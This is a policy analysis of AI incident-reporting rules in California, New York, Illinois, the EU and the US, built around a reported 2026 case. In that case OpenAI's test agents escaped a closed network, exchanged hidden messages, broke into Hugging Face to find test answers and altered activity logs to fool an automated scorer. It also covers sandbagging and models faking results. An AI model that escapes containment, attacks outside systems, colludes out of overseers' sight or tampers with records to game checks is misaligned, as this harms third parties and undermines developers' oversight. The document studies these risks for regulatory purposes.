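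The duty is weaker than it looks. The July draft would have made large developers publish these assessments, but the enacted law has them send summaries to the state in confidence. The duty also covers "any assessment" but sets no minimum, so a company that assesses its internal use less has less to send. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that rules of this kind reward companies for skipping assessments or doing them badly.

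The law's other main disclosure, a public transparency report on each new model, is better timed for misuse than for loss of control. The developer must publish it when it deploys the model, which means making the model available to outsiders for something other than development or testing. A developer can use a model in-house for a year without publishing a report.

New York and Illinois have followed California closely. Arnold and Llerena note that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a reportable incident in identical terms. The laws differ mainly in procedure. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. New York also lets its regulator write rules and raises the maximum penalty from $1 million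 to $3 million for repeat violations, but it lacks California's whistleblower protections. Amendments agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law replaced its original compute-cost test and its clause on distilled models with California's compute and revenue tests. Arnold and Llerena object to Illinois's limits on sharing what the state learns about internal use, because the federal government may need that information most.

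### The four reportable incidents

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or not, to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The committee's two analyses show how the legislature narrowed these categories during the summer of 2025.

| Kind of incident | Draft of July 2025 | Law as enacted | Risk it mainly serves |
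|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or removing them | Any such event | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Misuse, through theft |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | Reportable | Reportable | Both |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control |
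| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Reportable | Only if it also demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Loss of control |

Between the July 16 hearing and the September 5 version of the bill, the legislature narrowed some categories to cover only incidents that "actually result in harm". The September analysis lists this among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

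The enacted list treats the two risks differently, perhaps by accident. A developer has to report if its model escapes control and injures one person. It apparently doesn't have to report if someone uses the model to injure 30 people, unless someone stole the weights, because 30 injuries is below the catastrophic threshold. If an AI agent disrupted a hospital's computers and three patients came to harm, the developer would have to work out whether someone had directed the agent before it knew whether to file a report. California therefore has the difficulty with separate incident triggers described earlier, even though it uses one definition of catastrophic risk.

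The law's faster deadline has a related gap. When a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The September analysis gives the example of a developer that detects its model helping someone develop a bioweapon. But the 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm that has already happened. A finished weapon that has not yet hurt anyone is hard to fit into any of them. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, but the statute does not clearly require it to.

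### The intrusion

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure the previous weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an unknown attacker. The company did not know which model powered the agents, and suggested it was either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight model. It reported the matter to law enforcement, and for the next five days the event looked like misuse.

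On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals and was testing how well they could hack on a network without direct internet access. The agents found a way out of the network, searched for places that might hold the answers to the test, and broke into Hugging Face to look for them. Nobody had told them to leave the network or attack another company.

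The trouble had started more than two months before, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26. During training in May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving messages for one another, and some reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed signs of this in late May. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not understand their significance, and the company resumed its tests after fixing the flaws it knew about. By July 8, agents had found new ways to communicate and get online. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages over the following days, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The three investigators are from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an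 AI safety organisation.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI's first alert came on July 19, about a week after the attack peaked, and the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. OpenAI had been monitoring the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It concluded that if its current monitoring had been running, its security team would have been alerted more than a day before the break-in.

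The agents reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several of its credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. It had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and advise its users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI also found that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents took control of a research cluster within OpenAI's own network but did not affect customer data.

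OpenAI isolated the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Outsiders seem to have suffered little direct financial damage, and nobody was hurt.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Arnold and Llerena reviewed the four categories in July and concluded that the answer was "arguably" no. Three of the categories are quick to rule out.

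The first requires unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was injured, and OpenAI's account describes no access to weights.

The second requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The agents' conduct matches two of the three kinds in the definition, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful supervision and evaded the developer's control. But the required harm is missing. Even a $10 million clean-up would be only 1% of the threshold for property damage.

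The third, loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, does not apply because no one was hurt. Under the July 2025 draft, property damage would have been enough. The intrusion meant that another company's servers had to be rebuilt, which looks like property damage. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report it under that draft, if it counted as "loss of control", which the law does not define.

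The fourth takes more argument, because it doesn't require harm. It has three elements, and the event has to meet all of them.

The SB 53 trigger applies only if the agents used deceptive techniques against their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible but uncertain, since the agents might just have been using every means available to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. In the August investigation, Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had altered parts of the records of their own activity, but that their stated aim was always to fool an automated scorer, never people. The state could argue that this counts because the scorer was OpenAI's own means of checking its models. OpenAI could argue that it was like cheating on an exam, which is dishonest but different from deceiving the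 company about its controls.

The conduct must also fall outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes the law to exclude the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. It covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking on a set task inside a closed network, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. The wording supports their reading. On KQED's reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything a model did during a test. Some of the conduct in May and June also took place in training, where the exclusion would not apply.

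Finally, the event must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy. Greater skill at hacking makes a model's actions more consequential, but so do most improvements in AI, and an intrusion with no injuries and limited costs is far less severe than 50 deaths. It became easier to argue that the incident met this requirement on August 26, when OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control". A 15-day deadline counted from July 19 would have passed more than three weeks earlier.

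Covino and colleagues also think the event fell below the reporting thresholds in California, New York and Illinois. The strongest argument for a duty to report probably rests on the fourth category, and it requires a favourable reading of all three elements. It also depends on facts that outsiders learned only because OpenAI published them and let METR and Redwood investigate. Arnold and Llerena's main complaint about the law is that a developer often cannot know whether an incident involved deception or increased risk until someone has investigated, even though the report is meant to prompt that investigation.

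### How wide the category should be

SB 53's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told KQED that he still considers the law strong. He had worked with Governor Newsom on a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's much stricter SB 1047 a year earlier, and a narrower incident category may have been one of the concessions needed to get any law at all. The September analysis describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". On this view, the law did not fail in July, because the legislature never meant it to cover every breach.

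However, a wide category of reportable incidents serves transparency better than a narrow one. The legislature's findings call for timely reports so that officials can learn of "ongoing and emerging risks". Officials would learn of an incident that killed 50 people even without a report. Reports are most useful while the public harm is still small, but the enacted definition rarely requires them at that stage.

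A reporting bar could cover the intrusion without covering every attempt by a model to cheat on a task. That addresses the stronger defence of a high bar, which is that a low one would bring the state more reports than it could handle. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt were reportable, a handful of officials would receive thousands of reports about models that copied an answer or faked a screenshot. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies surely know of more, but an office could read several hundred short reports a year.

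Arnold and Llerena would have the law cover events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety or security. Developers would have to report loss of control or deception, but the duty to report would not depend on establishing either. To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena would allow slower or periodic reports for most events, let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and require urgent notices only for the few events that need a rapid response. A regulator with rule-making power could narrow or widen the list of covered events over time.

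The proposed category would have covered the intrusion from the first day, regardless of who had sent the agents. Hugging Face thought it was an outside attack, and OpenAI learned otherwise only after tracing the activity to its own tests. The proposal's weakest criterion is that the behaviour be "unexpected", because a developer decides what it expected, and one that predicts bad behaviour in a planning document could later claim that nothing surprising had happened. The other two criteria, advanced ability and failed security, are easier for an outsider to check.

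A wider category would not by itself have told the public much. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, the reports are exempt from public records requests. The state will publish anonymous, combined figures once a year, starting in 2027. OpenAI's voluntary accounts included dates, causes and missed warnings, far more than the form requires. They also came sooner, since OpenAI went public two days after its first alert.

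Voluntary disclosure worked unusually well here, partly because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and was looking for the culprit. It may not work as well when a model breaks into a company that never notices. When KQED reported on the intrusion in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures. Meta followed within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers that have disclosed nothing may have had no such failures, not noticed them, or kept them quiet, and SB 53 gives the state little means of telling which.

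### OpenAI's request and what followed

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. It now asked the state to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect their systems better throughout development. The Next Web reports that OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

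This definition has some advantages over the existing categories. It describes an event, so nobody has to prove deception or loss of control, and because it says "could", it applies even if no harm has been done. It would cover the July intrusion, but not an agent that sabotages its own developer's safety research or one that copies itself to rented servers without touching anyone's data, although both would be more worrying signs of lost control than many break-ins.

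The request also emphasizes the stage of a model's life, which was only a small part of the problem. SB 53 already applies to developers from the start of training, and its incident form has a box for internal use. The intrusion fell outside the reporting duty mainly because of the law's harm requirements and its test of increased catastrophic risk. Extending the law to training and evaluation would improve monitoring, but the reporting gap would remain unless the legislature also changed what counts as a critical safety incident.

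Some critics suspected that OpenAI's request for more regulation was self-interested. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, accepted that the protections might be necessary but said the new duties would push costs onto smaller developers and could protect established companies from competition (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made a similar argument in a letter to Newsom a year earlier, when it was resisting state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

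The strength of this objection depends on which companies the amendment would cover. If it applied only to large frontier developers, a start-up below the revenue line would have no new obligations. If it applied to every frontier developer, it would cover some young companies, but only those that had started training a model above the compute line, which costs roughly $100 million in computing. Continuous monitoring might still be a real burden for them, but a short incident report would not, so the worry about small rivals is a better argument against OpenAI's proposal than against Arnold and Llerena's.

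Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, teased OpenAI about its earlier conduct but welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers, and that it helps to hear it from OpenAI.

The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and no amendment to SB 53 appears to have followed. MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) reported on August 31 that the legislature had approved a separate bill, SB 813, which would create a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. Outside assessors might find weaknesses in a company's testing before a model does, but an assessment scheme does not change which incidents a developer must report.

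In November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, with Scott Singer as lead writer and Marta Ziosi among his co-authors. *Trust but Verify* defends the law's basic design. Because companies know most about their models, the law trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report presents this as a way to address two risks: early rules may lock in bad policy, and late ones may leave people exposed. It lists how to sort incident information among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also says the state will need to ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents, which suggests that Singer and his co-authors do not think it does yet.

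The technology department's review of the law, due by January 1, 2027, is limited to the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", all of which concern who is covered. It excludes "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk", so the department could recommend a lower compute threshold without addressing why the July intrusion went unreported under the law. Changes to those two definitions would have to start in the legislature.

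## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

California applies one definition of catastrophic risk to both misuse and loss of control. The EU also starts with a single legal class, which its AI Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, but developers of these models must assess weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control separately. The Act sets out which models belong in the class, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes the assessments.

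### Getting into the class

The European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of July 2026) sets out two ways a model can enter the class. The first is by having "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. The second is by being designated by the Commission, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

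The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats both misuse and loss of control as systemic risks. Its examples include lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons and "unintended issues of control" over autonomous models.

Article 52 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the capability condition or it becomes known that the model will. A company that has booked the chips for a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations already knows this, so the two weeks can start before training begins. If the company doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model anyway.

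According to a summary of the Commission's guidelines (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the developer can contest the presumption only with evidence about what the model can do. The makers of the three video generators that Epoch AI found above the threshold could presumably do this easily. But the guidelines seem not to let a developer concede that a model is highly capable and argue instead that it refuses dangerous requests or has never tried to escape a test.

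For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to weigh the criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. These are the model's size (parameters, training data and compute), the kinds of input and output it handles, its test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Commission presumes that a model has a wide reach if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Autonomy and tools bear mostly on loss of control and reach mostly on misuse, but none of the criteria concerns the model's propensities.

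The Commission can designate a model only if it is general-purpose and has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A mid-sized model that thousands of businesses rely on could qualify through its reach, but a model trained only on proteins could not, because it isn't general-purpose. A small language model fine-tuned on virology papers would be hard to designate unless the Commission counted the harm it might do as its "impact". Designation therefore does little about cheap, specialised models that can be misused but fall below a compute threshold.

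### One procedure for four risks

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. It covers these duties in a few lines, and the details are in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the Commission published in July 2025. The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

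For each of the four risks, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers outside evidence, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". The developer then compares the model with risk tiers, which are levels of danger that the developer has defined. Every tier must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

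Suppose a developer places a model in its top cyber risk tier if the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help, and in its top tier for loss of control if the model can hide a forbidden task from the company's monitoring for a whole working day. In tests, a new model manages the break-in, but the monitoring catches its attempts to hide a forbidden task within an hour every time. The developer must show that its safeguards make the cyber risk acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests underestimated the model. If it can't, it has to hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and assess it again. The good monitoring result doesn't offset the cyber risk, because each risk must be acceptable separately and the total risk must be acceptable too.

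The same testing rules apply to all four risks, although some are plainly aimed at either misuse or loss of control. For misuse, testers must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the criminals in the developer's scenarios. They must also limit the chance that the model deceives them, for instance by underperforming on purpose, which matters most for loss of control. Testers get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and under the Code 20 working days is enough for most tests. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is much like one that has already passed or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

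A separate commitment covers security, mainly against theft. The developer must plan for insiders and for attackers as strong as ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code's definition of an insider threat includes AI models, so the commitment also calls for sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that keep a model from copying out its own weights.

The whole commitment, including the sandboxes, lapses for any model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. That makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but not for the sandboxes, because a model is no less likely to break out of a company's network when a better one is freely available.

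### How the loss-of-control text differs

| | Weapons and cyber offence | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| What the entry describes | A model enables attacks or, for weapons, accidents | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| How serious it must be | Significantly lower barriers for malicious actors, or significantly greater impact; the cyberattacks are large-scale and sophisticated | No minimum in the entry |
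| What may cause it | For cyber offence, automated work such as finding flaws and scaling up attacks | Misalignment, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, resistance to changed goals, power-seeking and others |

The entries on weapons and cyber offence concern uplift, so a tester can compare what people achieve with the model and without it. The entry on loss of control describes a condition and lists things that might bring it about, but it has no such baseline. Samwald and colleagues ask readers to settle doubtful cases by the likelihood and severity of the harm. That should exclude an agent that ignores a single instruction, but it leaves a lot to the reader's judgement.

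A single appendix lists possible sources of risk for all four entries: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other features of a model's setting. An affordance is something the model has access to, such as a web browser or extra computing power. The capabilities include skill with weapons and hacking, evading oversight, and recognising a test. The propensities include lawlessness, power-seeking and colluding with other AI systems. The features of the setting include the degree of human oversight, the number of users, and the number and capability of people who might want to misuse the model. California's law has no comparable list.

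The Code of Practice requires developers to define risk tiers by capability and lets them add propensity. Using capability alone is reasonable for weapons, because among millions of users someone will eventually ask for help making one. For loss of control, it means that two models with the same ability to escape can sit in the same tier even if one tries to escape in a tenth of tests and the other never does. The case for the rule is that it errs on the side of caution. A model that is unable to escape will not escape, whatever its tendencies, while a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Developers can also still consider propensity when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

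### Models that no customer has used

Signatories must assess risk throughout a model's life, including during development. They choose trigger points, such as a certain amount of training compute or the moment before an agent first gets internet access, and run quick tests at each one. These tests need not meet the Code's full standards. Signatories must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and again when something important changes, such as the model's tools or permissions. For example, if an agent acquired an administrator's password in June, its developer could not rely on the results from March.

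The wording also covers internal use, because Samwald and colleagues define "use" to include the developer's own, and a signatory may proceed with development or use only if the risks are acceptable. But the fixed deadlines for a full assessment apply only to models placed on the market. The first assessment is due before launch, and after that a company's most capable models on the market generally need an updated one at least every six months. A model that a company doesn't release has neither deadline, so whether it ever gets a full assessment depends mostly on how the company interprets its own quick tests.

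The bigger difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Zhang Ying argues in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that testing, documentation, security and incident reporting all presuppose that the developer has put the model on the market. On that reading, the Act does not cover a dangerous research model until someone puts it on the market.

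This strict reading is open to doubt. The duty to notify can begin before training ends, which would be odd if the Act did not cover unreleased models. Samwald and colleagues also cite the Act's recitals for the principle that assessment covers development before launch. These arguments are strong for a model that its developer plans to release, but much weaker if the developer never intends to release it.

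In effect, a model enters the EU class by crossing the compute threshold and being placed on the market. The threshold applies equally to misuse and loss of control. Market placement is a far better trigger for misuse than for loss of control, which can begin before launch.

### The July intrusion under the EU rules

The Code's incident rules depend on what happened, and they set a separate deadline for each kind of event.

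| Event | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The same rule applies whether a thief copied the weights or the model copied them itself. The developer doesn't have to prove deception or loss of control, and it can fill gaps in the first report later. It must submit a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

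OpenAI has signed the Code in full. On July 20, 2026, it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, so by this schedule a first report was due by July 25. California's law probably did not require a report of the same event, mainly because nobody was hurt. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) also concludes that the intrusion was reportable in the EU, notes that OpenAI informed the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, and warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

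One weakness of the Act underlying the Code is that it does not list cyberattacks as such among the "serious incidents" that developers must report. The Act requires these reports without undue delay, according to the wording quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Its definition of a serious incident, as Agent Liability EU paraphrases it, covers death and serious damage to health, disrupted infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Only the Code adds cyberattacks, so a company that hasn't signed it could argue that a break-in that cost little to clean up is not a serious incident.

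It is also uncertain whether the reporting duty covered the model involved. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI identified the unreleased research model as chiefly responsible, and takes the Act's duties to begin when a model is placed on the market. The reporting duty might still have applied through GPT-5.6 Sol, since Arnold and Llerena describe only the research model as unreleased. The duty would be harder to apply to an intrusion by research models alone.

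Two other incidents involving OpenAI show that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI filed a report after its agents took over a German wiki, although they stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. The Next Web could not establish which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. OpenAI filed no formal report about a security incident known as "RubyGems", as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, but the AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

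The Code might have done more good in May, when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories don't have to report near misses separately, but they must treat them as possible grounds for reassessing a model and the company's whole safety framework. If the research model counted as a model under the Act, OpenAI arguably should have done a new assessment about six weeks before the attack.

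### Objections to the tiers and the list

Since developers write their own tiers, a company could set them just above what its next model is likely to do. The Huxiu article similarly concludes from the July intrusion that a company's review of itself cannot replace legal accountability. As a check on developers, Samwald and colleagues require signatories to justify their tiers and forecast when they will reach the next one. Signatories must also give the AI Office their unredacted framework, and a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. The Office can then compare frameworks from several companies and spot an unusually lax tier.

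Those checks should work better for weapons than for loss of control. An official who doubts a biological tier can ask whether the model helps a novice complete steps they would fail without it. There is no agreed equivalent test for whether a model can escape oversight, so the official would mostly be comparing one company's guess with another's. Fixed tiers in the Code would have the same problem and would be harder to correct once they proved wrong.

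Some critics think the rules cover too much. Meta refused to sign the Code, claiming that it restricts innovation. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies but expected the compute threshold to cover hundreds of models within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold or adding capability tests, to settle rebuttals quickly, and to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models.

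The requirement that a risk be specific to frontier models is a problem for regulating misuse. If cheap models can give the same help with a pathogen as the best ones, the danger is greater than before but no longer meets the requirement. This is less of a problem for loss of control, which depends more on the newest models.

The list can also look too short because it leaves out risks such as concentration of power, major accidents and radicalising content. Signatories must still consider these, but may judge them by other criteria if tiers aren't suitable. This seems a fair compromise, since a measurable tier for concentration of power would be very hard to write. The list also separates kinds of misuse from each other, as well as from loss of control. Weapons and cyber offence each have their own scenarios and tiers, so a developer with good biological safeguards still has to address hacking.

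It also avoids a dispute over classification. A model that hacks a company without being instructed to poses both cyber offence and loss of control risks. The developer has to assess both anyway, so it gains little by classifying the case as one or the other.

### Who has signed, and what the AI Office has done

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The list does not include Meta or the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

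A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the Act, as Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* points out in Meta's case, but it has not agreed to the Code's commitments. Meta, which also disclosed a containment failure in July, has made no promise to report a cyberattack within five days. For signatories, the European Commission has said it will focus on whether they follow the Code.

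The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI went public. The Next Web reported that the Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to models, and that a company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The unit responsible had 36 people at the time, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding another 38 to monitor AI companies. The Code's drafters had wanted 100 people in the Office's safety unit alone.

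The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Huxiu puts the number of recipients at more than 30. The Office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

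The Commission sharpened its tone in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall is a strong remedy for misuse because it cuts off the users, but it would do little about a research model running on its developer's own servers.

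In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Anthropic's models had got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had briefed the Commission by July 31, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), they later handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. Without naming the companies, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, described requests about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments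 they cannot break out of. One set of requests therefore covers both misuse and loss of control, though none of this is a finding that either company broke the law.

Constantin cites lawyers who argue that, because of the research exemption, the Act does not cover such tests. Even if they are right, the AI Office can still question OpenAI and Anthropic about the models they sell. Article 51 lets the Commission change the compute threshold without new legislation. But the research exemption is part of the Act's definition of a model, so removing it would require amending the Act.

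## The June 2026 US executive order on cyber-capable models

The EU's Code of Practice makes developers assess four risks separately, while the US government has built a review of new models around one ability, hacking. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the order that set up the review, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), Anthropic delayed the release and gave a preview to 150 important organisations in cyber defence, hoping they could fix the flaws before criminals found them. The order makes that arrangement a standing procedure.

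An earlier draft would have set a 90-day review period. Hours before the planned ceremony, Trump refused to sign it because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The final version allows 30 days for review.

### How a model becomes "covered"

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave a group of agencies 60 days to write a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have reached that level, but must first consult other officials, including the head of CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

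The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners," and can work with officials to choose those partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days, since this limited release comes first.

The section ends by ruling out any mandatory licence. The administration could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute authorising it, according to an analysis in Just Security.

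The NSA's label is therefore a coverage trigger that imposes no legal duty. A developer can refuse access but can't avoid the classification, as Christopher Koopman, head of the technology-policy group the Abundance Institute, wrote. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a memo from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) found no penalty for staying out of the program, but they expect that companies that do so may be worse placed to win government contracts or get early access to models as trusted partners.

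### What followed

The administration restricted two companies' models before the framework existed. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly got Fable 5 to perform hacking tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) recounts that Fable 5 returned after 19 days, once Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic maintained that other released models could already do what had alarmed the government.

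On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company in advance to restrict a launch. Fortune (2026) noted that the model was below the "critical" level on OpenAI's cyber scale. But according to Quartz (2026), both OpenAI and the administration considered it about as capable as Mythos 5. In practice, a reported jailbreak seems to have triggered the first restriction, and GPT-5.6's similarity to Mythos 5 may have triggered the second.

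The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these episodes made the programme voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view by late June.

The 60 days ended on August 1. Two days later the White House announced that the framework was complete, and on August 4 its staff went through it with the leading developers. The White House has not published the framework, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its main terms, citing people briefed on the meetings. It covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials asked for models close to release instead of early versions. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according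 to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

No designation, benchmark score or signed agreement under the framework appears to have become public. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, spoke of many conversations with developers but named no companies. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operational, or that any company had supplied a model through it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

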